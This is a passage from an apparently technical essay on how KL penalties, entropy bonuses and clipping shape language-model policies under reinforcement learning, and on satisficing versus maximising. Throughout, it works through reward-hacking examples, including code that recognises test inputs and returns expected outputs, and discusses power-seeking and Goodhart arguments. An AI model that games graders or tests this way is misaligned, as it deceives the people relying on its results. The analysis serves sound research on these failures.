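Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested how closely real training follows the exponential formula. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to choose which of eight safety tests to run next, and separately to choose the next step in checking a physics solution. Each option had a fixed reward that the model couldn't see. The formula's predicted changes in the choice probabilities correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. However, Song and Zhu had to fit a β about three times the nominal one, which they attribute to rounds ending before the policy reached the optimum. The fitted and nominal values were nearly equal when the penalty was strong.

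Many runs use penalties far too weak to produce this kind of balance. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β at 0.0001. At that value, the optimal policy's odds of a right answer are e<sup>10,000</sup> times the reference policy's, so it reaches the ceiling on any problem the reference policy could conceivably solve. If such a run levels off below the ceiling, either the policy has stopped short of the optimum or something else is limiting it, such as a failure to sample better answers.

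### A hack that earns more

Now suppose that a task has an honest solution and a hack. The reference policy produces the honest solution with probability 0.3 and the hack with probability one in a million. The honest solution earns 1, the hack earns 1.5 because of a fault in the grader, and everything else earns 0. At the optimum,

hack probability / honest probability = (0.000001 / 0.3) × exp(0.5/β).

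When β is 0.1, the exponential is about 148, and the hack's share of the two is 0.05%. The exponential rises to about 22,000 and the share to 7% when β is 0.05, and to about 17 million and 98% when β is 0.03. Cutting the penalty by a little more than a factor of three takes the policy from almost never hacking to almost always doing so. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety in trained models to the same exponential, because it turns modest differences in reward into enormous differences in probability.

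The policy switches to the hack when the extra 0.5 of reward outweighs the extra KL penalty. The honest solution is 300,000 times as common under the reference policy, so moving all the probability from it to the hack increases the KL divergence by ln 300,000, or 12.6 nats. The penalty is β times the divergence, so the switch happens once β falls below 0.5/12.6, or about 0.04.

At β = 0.1, the reward curve would flatten at almost exactly 1, even though 1.5 is available. The policy would look like a satisficer that had settled for an honest solution, but only the KL penalty would be keeping it from the hack. A real satisficer with an aspiration level of 1 would accept either solution and ignore the extra 0.5. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, suggest modelling a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. If it picks in proportion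 to the reference policy's probabilities, it chooses the hack about once in 300,000 times. This result depends on the aspiration level, because at 1.2 only the hack would be acceptable.

These figures describe the optimum, but a run can reinforce the hack only after sampling it. With 16 rollouts per visit to the prompt, a one-in-a-million output would appear about once in 62,500 visits, unless training on other prompts had already made it more common.

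### Ties go to the reference policy

If the hack and the honest solution both earn 1, their exponential factors cancel. The hack stays 300,000 times rarer than the honest solution at every β, and the policy divides its outputs between them as a satisficer with an aspiration level of 1 would. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a good but unusual solution more likely relative to a more usual one that earns the same reward.

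Simon's rule settles ties by the order of search, and the reference policy plays a similar role in training, partly because rollouts tend to find its most common answers first. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separates this sampling effect from the effect of the optimum. Suppose that two correct solutions have reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02. A group of 16 rollouts includes the common one 97% of the time and the rare one 28% of the time, so training may never reward the rare one. Even when both rewards are known, each solution gains in proportion to its original probability, and the common one remains ten times as likely.

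The tie-break favours honest solutions only when the reference policy produces them more often than hacks. On a hard programming task, the model might write a correct program once in a million attempts, but write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs once in a thousand. If both pass the tests, the hack makes up 99.9% of passing answers at every β. At β = 0.1, the policy would pass about 96% of the time, nearly always by hacking. The satisficer with an aspiration level of 1 would not distinguish between the two either. For the honest solution to become as likely as the hack, it would need an extra reward of β × ln 1,000, or about 0.69 at β = 0.1.

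| Hack's share of the two solutions | Ordinary task, hack earns 1.5 | Ordinary task, equal rewards | Hard task, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.0003% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 7% | 0.0003% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.03 | 98% | 0.0003% | 99.9% |
| Satisficer with aspiration level 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 99.9% |

Only the first column can distinguish a KL-regularised policy from a satisficer. The equal-reward columns assume training without noise. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, but that in practice sampling noise makes their proportions drift.

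### When every rollout scores the same

In zero-variance groups, the KL penalty is the only influence left. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes GRPO's push on each sampled token as one term proportional to the advantage plus

β × (π<sub>ref</sub>/π − 1).

When the advantage is zero, only the second term remains. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.3, the term is −0.67β, which makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the term is +3β, which makes the token more likely.

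When the policy always solves a prompt, the KL penalty pulls it back towards the reference policy. If this causes failures to reappear, the reward gradient returns and pushes the policy away from it again. Simon's seller has no such tendency to slip back after finding a good price. The penalty also pulls the policy back on prompts it never solves. This may restore some variety that training had removed, but only by moving the policy towards what the reference policy already did.

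This term also turns out to enforce a different penalty from the one in the objective. Averaged over the policy's samples, it gives the gradient for KL(reference ‖ policy), with the two policies swapped. The swapped divergence charges the policy for neglecting what the reference does and charges very little for making a rare output common. Huang and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty in this direction, which has the form

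π(y) = β × π<sub>ref</sub>(y) / (λ − r(y)).

In the example where the hack earns 1.5, this formula gives the hack about 94% of the two solutions' combined probability at β = 0.1, while the exponential formula gives it 0.05%. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and assumes that training finds the hack. Still, a coefficient that looks safe under one formula may offer little protection in code that implements the other. Ties are the same under both formulas, because solutions with equal rewards get equal multipliers.

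### Resetting or dropping the reference

In NVIDIA's run, the KL term came to dominate the loss, and the updates shrank. In response, the researchers replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy and reset the optimiser's state. After the first reset, with everything else unchanged, validation scores that had begun to fall started to improve again. Later resets often coincided with new data or other changes, so they are harder to interpret.

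A satisficer that had already met its standard would have no reason to start improving again just because the reference policy had moved. The renewed progress therefore fits the idea that training had settled where the reward gradient and the KL penalty balanced, although resetting the optimiser may also have helped. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01. A penalty that small can dominate only when the reward gradient has nearly vanished or the estimated divergence has spiked, and NVIDIA did see such spikes.

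The effects of resets accumulate. Song and Zhu prove that if every round reaches its optimum, m rounds, each with a fresh reference, produce the same policy as one run with β divided by m. In the example where the hack earns 1.5 and β is 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of hacking by 148. The policy hacks 0.05% of the time after the first round, 7% after the second, 92% after the third and 99.9% after the fourth. Average reward in those rounds levels off at about 1.00, 1.03, 1.46 and 1.50. From the first round to the second, reward rises by only 3%, while hacking becomes more than a hundred times as common.

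Verma describes what he calls reference drift, in which reward rises steadily and the KL divergence keeps growing while scores on held-out tasks fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. He recommends a β of at least 0.001 and would rather keep the original reference and strengthen the penalty, or stop earlier, than refresh the reference. But at β = 0.001, the penalty on the hack's extra 12.6 nats would be only about 0.013, far less than the 0.5 in reward that the hack gains. A penalty at that minimum might slow the move towards such a hack but would not change where training settles.

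Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) view resets more favourably in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a summarisation task, they found that resets led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. They think hacks often lie on sharp peaks, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot, and that resets steer training towards flatter regions. This is compatible with Song and Zhu's result, because that result concerns where training would eventually end up, and most runs stop well before then.

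Some developers drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples on tasks with rule-based rewards, and warn that dropping it with a reward model or an AI judge risks reward hacking. Those in favor of dropping it argue that a model learning to reason has to move far from its starting point. NVIDIA says this holds mainly for models not already trained on worked examples, and that a small penalty helped its own model, which could already reason.

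With no penalty, the optimal policy produces only the outputs with the highest reward, so in the example it would always hack. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a narrow set of outputs to maximising average reward itself, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, the starting policy still influences which one the policy settles on, because it generates the first rollouts, but if chance then favours one of them, nothing pulls the policy back.

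### Whether the penalty prevents bad outcomes

Some limit on optimisation may be necessary. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong goal about outcomes does worse than one acting at random. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value. The KL penalty is a common way to limit how far a language model goes in pursuit of reward, but there are reasons to doubt that it limits the right thing.

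The KL penalty only weakly discourages bad habits that the reference policy already has. If the reference takes a shortcut 10% of the time, taking it every time adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. *ARMOR* (2026) tested a penalty on a maths model, starting from the version with the peak validation score and using that version as the reference. Without a penalty, performance began to fall immediately. The ordinary KL penalty did not keep training stable while still letting the model improve. The paper's explanation is that a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference already contains them.

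Kwa and colleagues consider what happens when the reward is sometimes wrong by a huge amount. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. If the error is heavy-tailed, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising that chance to 1/t adds at least 1 to the average reward, because the rare outputs each score more than t. The KL divergence this requires is about 0.013 nats when t is 1,000 and about 0.00003 nats when t is a million. By going far enough into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, and its average true value need be no higher than the reference policy's. If the chance instead falls off as e<sup>−t</sup>, raising it to 1/t requires about 1 nat even when t is very large.

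The result shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would usually find these exact policies. The result also requires errors with no practical upper limit, so it doesn't apply to a pass/fail grader or a hack worth at most 1.5. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched one of the models for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.026.

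They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. They think real errors probably violate the independence assumption, because outputs that fool a reward model tend to be bad in other ways. Their result extends to satisficers. If the error is heavy-tailed enough and independent of true value, an agent that picks at random among outputs above a threshold does no better than the reference policy as the threshold rises towards infinity. The proof doesn't cover a satisficer with a modest threshold.

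Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object to a language model's usual reference policy, an imitation of people, because an imitator is uncertain about what people would do in situations it has never seen. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it observes and favours the simpler ones. One hypothesis is that these people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximises reward. The imitator gives this some probability, because past behaviour cannot rule it out and a program that describes normal behaviour needs only a short addition to describe it. A policy can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event with only a single, fairly small increase in KL divergence. The bound on that increase doesn't depend on how trustworthy the people were, and it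 grows extremely slowly with more training data.

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, a language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher's total KL divergence from the reference policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scoring model gave each one a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost none. An AI judge preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons.

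They first tried an ordinary fixed penalty, but it either stopped the policy from learning anything or became negligible once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward. The penalty's effect is similarly all-or-nothing in the worked example, where hacking goes from rare to dominant over a small range of β.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic and that the experiment supports only part of the argument. The theory relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe, but silence in the experiment was simple for other reasons. They propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any hypothesis it still treats as plausible, and asks for help when these probabilities total far less than one. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people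 the imitator learned from. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

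## How entropy bonuses, clipping and drift keep a policy changing

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to an earlier model. Other parts of training affect how widely the policy spreads its probability across choices, regardless of which choices it favors. The standard measure of this spread is entropy, the average of −ln π over the policy's sampled choices. A policy that gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its entropy is about 0.17 nats. Researchers usually report the average entropy over all token positions in a batch of rollouts.

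### The entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus, training maximises

average reward + α × entropy,

where α is the reward added for each nat. If a reference policy gave all N possible outputs the same probability, the KL divergence from it would be ln N minus the policy's entropy. Rewarding entropy therefore amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, and the optimum is the KL formula without the reference term:

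π(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z.

In the earlier example, a KL penalty kept the honest solution 300,000 times as common as an equally rewarded hack. An entropy bonus alone would make the two equally likely. The sail-problem run used both terms, so its optimum is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub><sup>β/(α+β)</sup> × exp(r/(α+β)), where α is the entropy coefficient and β is the KL coefficient. If the two coefficients are equal, the ratio shrinks to the square root of 300,000, or about 550.

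Training moves towards this optimum much faster for some options than for others. The bonus pushes an option's raw score by −π(ln π + H), where π is the option's probability and H is the entropy. If the two main options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the push on the second is about 0.2, while the push on a one-in-a-million option is about 15,000 times weaker. In practice, the bonus mostly raises the probability of alternatives that the policy still samples occasionally.

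A uniform reference also gives probability to nonsense tokens. Suppose one token out of 100,000 is right and earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. At α = 0.1, the optimal policy picks the right token only 18% of the time, because there are so many wrong ones. At α = 0.05, it picks the right one 99.98% of the time. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Cui and colleagues that were similarly sensitive to the coefficient. Small coefficients stabilised entropy without beating the baseline, and large ones made entropy explode.

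Simon's seller stops looking once an offer is good enough, but a policy at this optimum keeps sampling. If two solutions earn full reward, it samples both, along with occasional failures. It also doesn't search harder when results are poor. At α = 0.1, options that earn 0.3 and 0.2 get 73% and 27% of the probability, and so do options that earn 0.9 and 0.8, because only the difference in reward matters. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.5 would keep looking in the first case and accept either option in the second.

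### How updates narrow a policy

In the many runs without an entropy bonus, the policy often becomes nearly deterministic, which researchers call entropy collapse. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trace this collapse to the relationship between advantages and probabilities. Reinforcing an option that is already likely sharpens the distribution, and reinforcing an unlikely one flattens it. Negative advantages have the opposite effects. If a model tends to be right when it is confident, most of the reinforcement goes to options that were already likely.

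In GRPO, the effects of above-average and below-average rollouts on entropy don't cancel, even though advantages average zero within each group. While training Qwen3-4B-Base, Li, Wang and colleagues found that the policy consistently gave higher probability to its above-average rollouts than to its below-average ones (*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, 2026). An update changes entropy more when the policy is more confident in the rollout, so reinforcing the successes removes more entropy than penalising the failures restores. The favoured solutions then appear more often in later batches, which reinforces them further.

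The plain policy gradient can narrow a policy even among equally good answers. It changes each answer's raw score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If correct solutions earn 1 and failures earn 0, and two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the average reward is 0.9. Their scores then rise by 0.06 and 0.03, so the more common solution becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

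*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models. Once a problem is effectively saturated, further updates keep concentrating probability on the solutions the model samples most often, without expanding what it can solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no observed success, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

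Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that the narrowing spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. They counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once as training went on, and compared this with repeated sampling from the untrained base model. The base model eventually solved more. On questions that the trained model had not yet solved, it also produced fewer different answers than the base model did. They suggest that concentrating on known answers to solved questions reduces variety everywhere. Narrowing limited to solved problems would look a lot like Simon's rule, since his seller keeps looking for a buyer for one house after he has sold another.

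*Understanding Diversity Collapse* also reports that a fair number of initially unsolvable problems became solvable during standard training, so collapse doesn't rule out new successes.

### Clipping, with and without information in the reward

GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts. To keep the policy close to the version that produced the batch, it computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Training stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds an upper limit, often 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below a lower limit, often 0.8.

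The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.2, because even a probability of 1 would give a ratio of only 1.11. A token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens, which lowers entropy compared with unclipped training. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops training from pushing rare tokens much lower. For a token at 0.01, that push stops at 0.008.

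Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with random rewards in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school maths problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The expected reward was 0.5 whatever the policy did, so it stayed on a plateau throughout training. Entropy still fell when both clipping limits were set 0.2 away from 1. It also fell in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the two rewards had unequal probabilities or the rewards were drawn from a bell curve. Without the upper limit, the Qwen model's entropy rose.

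Under random rewards, the unclipped part of the update doesn't change entropy on average, so the researchers attribute the fall in entropy to clipping. The effect depends on how peaked a pretrained model's choices already are. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions. When the researchers started from a network with random weights, whose choices are close to uniform, entropy hardly changed over 30 passes through the data.

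The policies in these runs narrowed even though no answer was more likely to be rewarded than another, so they had no successful behaviour to settle on. This is strong evidence against treating narrowing as a sign that a policy has found a good enough behaviour.

With real rewards, entropy fell even without the upper clipping limit, so clipping is only part of the cause. Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by copying a partly trained model and its optimiser state, then changing only the limits for the next update. The upper limit reduced entropy and the lower limit increased it, whether or not the other was applied.

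They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths, with three runs per setting. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| Clipping | Average success per attempt | Success within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper limit hardly changed the average success rate but raised the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts by five percentage points. Two policies with similar average success rates can therefore differ in how many problems they solve at least once.

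Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before comparing them, which makes the ratio slightly too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, so entropy falls. When they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit number format in a run with Qwen3-8B and DAPO, which uses a higher upper limit than GRPO, entropy rose quickly instead of collapsing as it had before.

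### Controlling entropy

A fixed bonus can't adapt as training changes, which is one reason Petrenko and colleagues prefer controllers. Their controller ADAPO compares current entropy with its value at the start of training. If entropy is too low, ADAPO makes the increase allowed by the upper clipping limit 5% larger, and if entropy is too high, it does the reverse. Another controller, REPO-R, adjusts the advantages so that rare correct choices are reinforced more and rare mistakes are penalized less.

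They tested both controllers on competition maths and on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. With GRPO, entropy fell by nearly 90% during training. The two controllers kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modified. They also trained Qwen3-8B on one kind of task and then on the other. The model first trained with GRPO did much worse at the second stage than models that had kept their entropy. It had lost some of its ability to search, unlike a seller who stops looking but can start again when he has another house to sell.

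The controllers come closer to Simon's rule than a fixed bonus does, since they widen the search when a measured quantity falls below a set level, but that quantity is entropy rather than success. ADAPO would widen the search of a low-entropy policy even if it always succeeded, and narrow the search of a high-entropy policy even if it always failed.

Entrocraft controls entropy by discarding rollouts with positive advantages when entropy is below the target range and those with negative advantages when it is above. Li and colleagues, who developed the method, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 maths samples and compared Entrocraft with GRPO, with a higher upper clipping limit, and with Clip-Cov, which clips tokens selectively to preserve entropy. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

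| Method | MATH-500 after 100,000 samples | MATH-500 after 400,000 | AIME 2025 after 100,000 | AIME 2025 after 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Higher upper limit | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

GRPO gained little after the first 100,000 samples, while the other methods kept improving with the same starting model and data. GRPO's plateau was therefore below what the model could learn from this data.

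More entropy can also make results worse. Clip-Cov reached 79.7% on MATH-500 after 300,000 samples, then dropped as its entropy exploded. Entrocraft became unstable with a constant entropy target of 0.5, because late in training there were too few failed rollouts left to raise entropy reliably. It did best when the target fell steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, so the policy's search narrowed on a preset schedule, regardless of how well it was doing. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL*, moving the lower clipping limit from 0.8 to 0.9 increased entropy but gave worse results.

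### Training past a plateau

Narrowing can also produce a plateau that eventually ends by itself. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that reward can rise steadily while the best answer becomes extremely rare. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.17, another earns 0.9 and has a probability of 0.5, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many answers that earn nothing. The average reward is 0.62. The plain policy gradient raises the best answer's raw score by 0.17 × 0.38, or about 0.06, and the second-best answer's by 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14. Both scores rise relative to those of the answers that earn nothing, so average reward rises. But the second-best answer's score rises so much more that the best answer's probability falls slightly.

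The proof uses a task in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training first makes that answer exponentially rare, which leaves almost no gradient towards it, so the policy goes through a long plateau before it recovers. During the plateau, the gradient is still moving the policy very slowly towards the best answer, though an observer might take it for a satisficer.

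The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the problem. A KL penalty to a fixed reference doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal final policy pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer has become rare. Resetting the reference allows a stronger penalty at each stage, so the policy can still reach the best answer.

NVIDIA's training programme is the longest practical test of this approach described here. It used about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. By the end of the fifth run, the gains that followed the first reset had begun to level off. For the sixth and seventh runs, the researchers reset twice more and doubled the number of rollouts per prompt to 32, and validation scores rose again. The extra rollouts may have contributed, since a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least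 one success in 16 attempts and an 81% chance in 32. For the eighth run, the researchers doubled the model's maximum answer length, which brought small gains on hard maths and larger ones elsewhere.

The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the starting model on maths, 13.9 on coding, 25.1 on science, 18.1 on following instructions and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains include progress made before the first plateau. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model had not followed even on easy puzzles.

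The researchers also compared sampling temperatures in the seventh run. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common in rollouts. A temperature of 1.2 gave better progress than lower settings, even though the model was already strong and might have been expected to gain more from refining what it did well. The higher temperature delayed the collapse in entropy but didn't prevent it.

### What can change while reward is flat

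Average reward can stay level while a policy's outputs get longer or shorter, lose variety, or change in individual situations. Park and colleagues' random-reward runs are the clearest measured case of lost variety, because the expected reward couldn't change.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how a policy's answers can change length even when length isn't rewarded. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so each token in a correct 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a correct 1,000-token answer. This favours short answers among successes but long ones among failures, where each token of a long answer is penalised less. A policy therefore tends towards shorter answers when it usually succeeds and longer ones when it usually fails. The paper describes the effect as small in GRPO and larger in GSPO, a variant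 that clips whole responses.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the average length of a model's responses under GRPO held steady briefly, then fell to almost nothing. The paper interprets the drop as a shortcut to outcome reward, so reward may still have been rising for part of the decline. In pilot runs described in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), length instead levelled off along with performance under GRPO, but kept growing slowly under GSPO.

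The classic study of changes in individual choices, *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), examined DQN, a method that estimates the value of each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. On Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, each update still switched the preferred action in about 5% of states. In Pong, the agent's play was arguably optimal by then.

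Such changes can leave the score unchanged because many choices don't matter, such as which way to steer while falling. Schaul and colleagues attribute this churn to noisy updates to a network in which each update affects every state. Churn fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear one, but not when they held the training data fixed. Churn also helped the agents explore. Most still learned well without the random moves that DQN normally adds, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed much of the churn from the agents' behaviour. Part of these agents' search therefore came from noise that continued whether they were winning or losing.

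*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) later showed how changes in value estimates and in the policy can reinforce each other. Language models may churn less, because they sample each token from a probability distribution. If the probabilities of the top two tokens go from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, the most probable token changes but the model's behaviour hardly does. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026), which builds on the work on churn, describes policies as becoming more stable as training progresses.

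The usual measurements may miss some of the movement in language models. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) tracked the probability that a model assigns to the text of its prompts. This distribution kept moving away from where it began, while the KL divergence of the model's responses stayed nearly flat. Even this steady movement could be random, since a random walk also tends to end up further from its start.

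Repeating a run with different random seeds would help separate directed change from drift. An entropy bonus, a clipping limit or a length bias should push most runs the same way, as clipping did in Park and colleagues' experiments, even if nobody intended it. Drift among equally rewarded answers should move each run differently, with little average change in any one direction. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options would also vary from run to run, so drift alone can't rule out satisficing. If most runs move the same way after reward stops rising, that is harder to reconcile with indifference, and researchers would need to look for the cause in the training process.

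## What a flat reward curve leaves open about the finished policy

Gradients, penalties and noise act on a policy only during training. Once an engineer stops a run at its plateau and fixes the weights, any standard the policy has for "good enough" has to show in its choices. We can't identify that standard from the reward curve, because policies that choose for quite different reasons can earn the same reward on every training task.

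### Three policies with the same plateau

Suppose a coding task's usual solution earns 1, the highest score available in training, and everything else earns 0. A maximiser predicts each option's score and picks the option with the highest. A satisficer picks the first option it expects to earn at least 0.8, and it considers the usual solution first. A habitual policy writes the usual solution because training strengthened whatever produces it, and nothing inside it represents the score. All three earn 1 every time, so their reward curves are flat at the same height.

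The table shows what each would choose if the payoffs changed while the weights stayed fixed, assuming the maximiser and the satisficer know the new payoffs.

| Usual solution pays | Alternative pays | Maximiser | Satisficer (threshold 0.8) | Habitual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0 | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| 1 | 1.5 | Alternative | Usual | Usual |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Alternative | Alternative | Usual |
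| 0.5 | 0.2 | Usual | Keeps looking | Usual |

Adding an option with a reward of 1.5 changes only the maximiser's choice, and only if the maximiser has information about that reward. Otherwise it also stays with the usual solution. The satisficer and the habitual policy choose differently only when the usual solution's reward is below 0.8, as in the earlier test for a saturated policy. The last column would be the same for a policy that aims to solve the problem properly, because its choices don't depend on the score either.

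### Whether reward becomes the policy's goal

Turner argues that reward strengthens behaviour without becoming the policy's goal, which gives a reason to expect something like the last column. He adds that a robot that already cares about tidiness may even have a reason to avoid the reward button, if it understands that pressing the button would train it to care about the button at the expense of tidiness. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes the more modest claim that reward shapes how a policy generalises but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in situations unlike its training.

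Critics reply that training selects for high reward. Whenever the highest-scoring action differs from doing the task, a policy that predicts the score and acts on the prediction earns more than one that just does the task, so over time the gradient should favour it. Turner's defenders point to incomplete exploration. If the policy never tries an action that scores well without doing the task, pursuing the score earns the same reward as pursuing the task, and the gradient favours neither. The critics answer that this requires a reward that matches the task almost perfectly in practice, and that few rewards do. Selection stops once every rollout earns the maximum reward, so this dispute is about what training selected before that point.

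Another reply concerns model-based agents, which predict the consequences of their options and choose by predicted reward, so they do aim at reward. Turner later said that his argument was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without building a model of what actions lead to. Some critics expect any very capable agent to choose by predicted reward, citing people, who plan their important decisions. But people also die for others, and most say they would refuse a machine that simulated a maximally rewarding life. The type of algorithm also doesn't settle what a policy aims at, because a language model trained with GRPO, a model-free method, can still reason about what a grader will accept before it answers.

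### What a satisficer does above its threshold

The satisficer in the table considers the usual solution first, and that detail determines the second row. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, objects that calling an agent a "satisficer" doesn't specify such details. His example is an agent that wants an expected utility of at least 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could also rewrite itself as a maximiser that presses the button, or write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction and then press it. All three plans meet the standard. The definition doesn't require a satisficer to do only the minimum, though people tend to imagine it that way, and Armstrong concludes that designers who want restraint have to build it in.

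If one answers that the agent will avoid effort because effort has a downside, the problem that Giarlotta and Petralia raised returns, since an agent that weighs effort against results is maximising again.

Turner and Tadepalli fill the gap by having their satisficer pick uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility reaches the threshold. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which the player can be killed by a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. With a threshold of 3, the satisficer always survives in the two assignments where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass, and it chooses between them with equal probability. It is never more likely to choose death than survival, while a maximiser chooses death in the two assignments where death is worth 10.

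More generally, they prove that, for most ways of assigning utilities, such a satisficer is more likely to choose from a larger set of outcomes than from a smaller one, and that the same is true of maximisers and several other kinds of agent. They link this result to power-seeking because staying alive keeps more outcomes available.

Knowing that a policy satisfices lets us predict almost nothing about reward hacking unless we also know how it picks among acceptable options. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces an honest solution 300,000 times as often as a hack. If both are good enough, Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer hacks half the time, and it would hack 90% of the time if there were nine distinct hacks and one honest solution. Kwa and colleagues' version follows the reference policy's proportions, so it almost never hacks. Simon's seller would never hack if he considered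 the honest solution first.

### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

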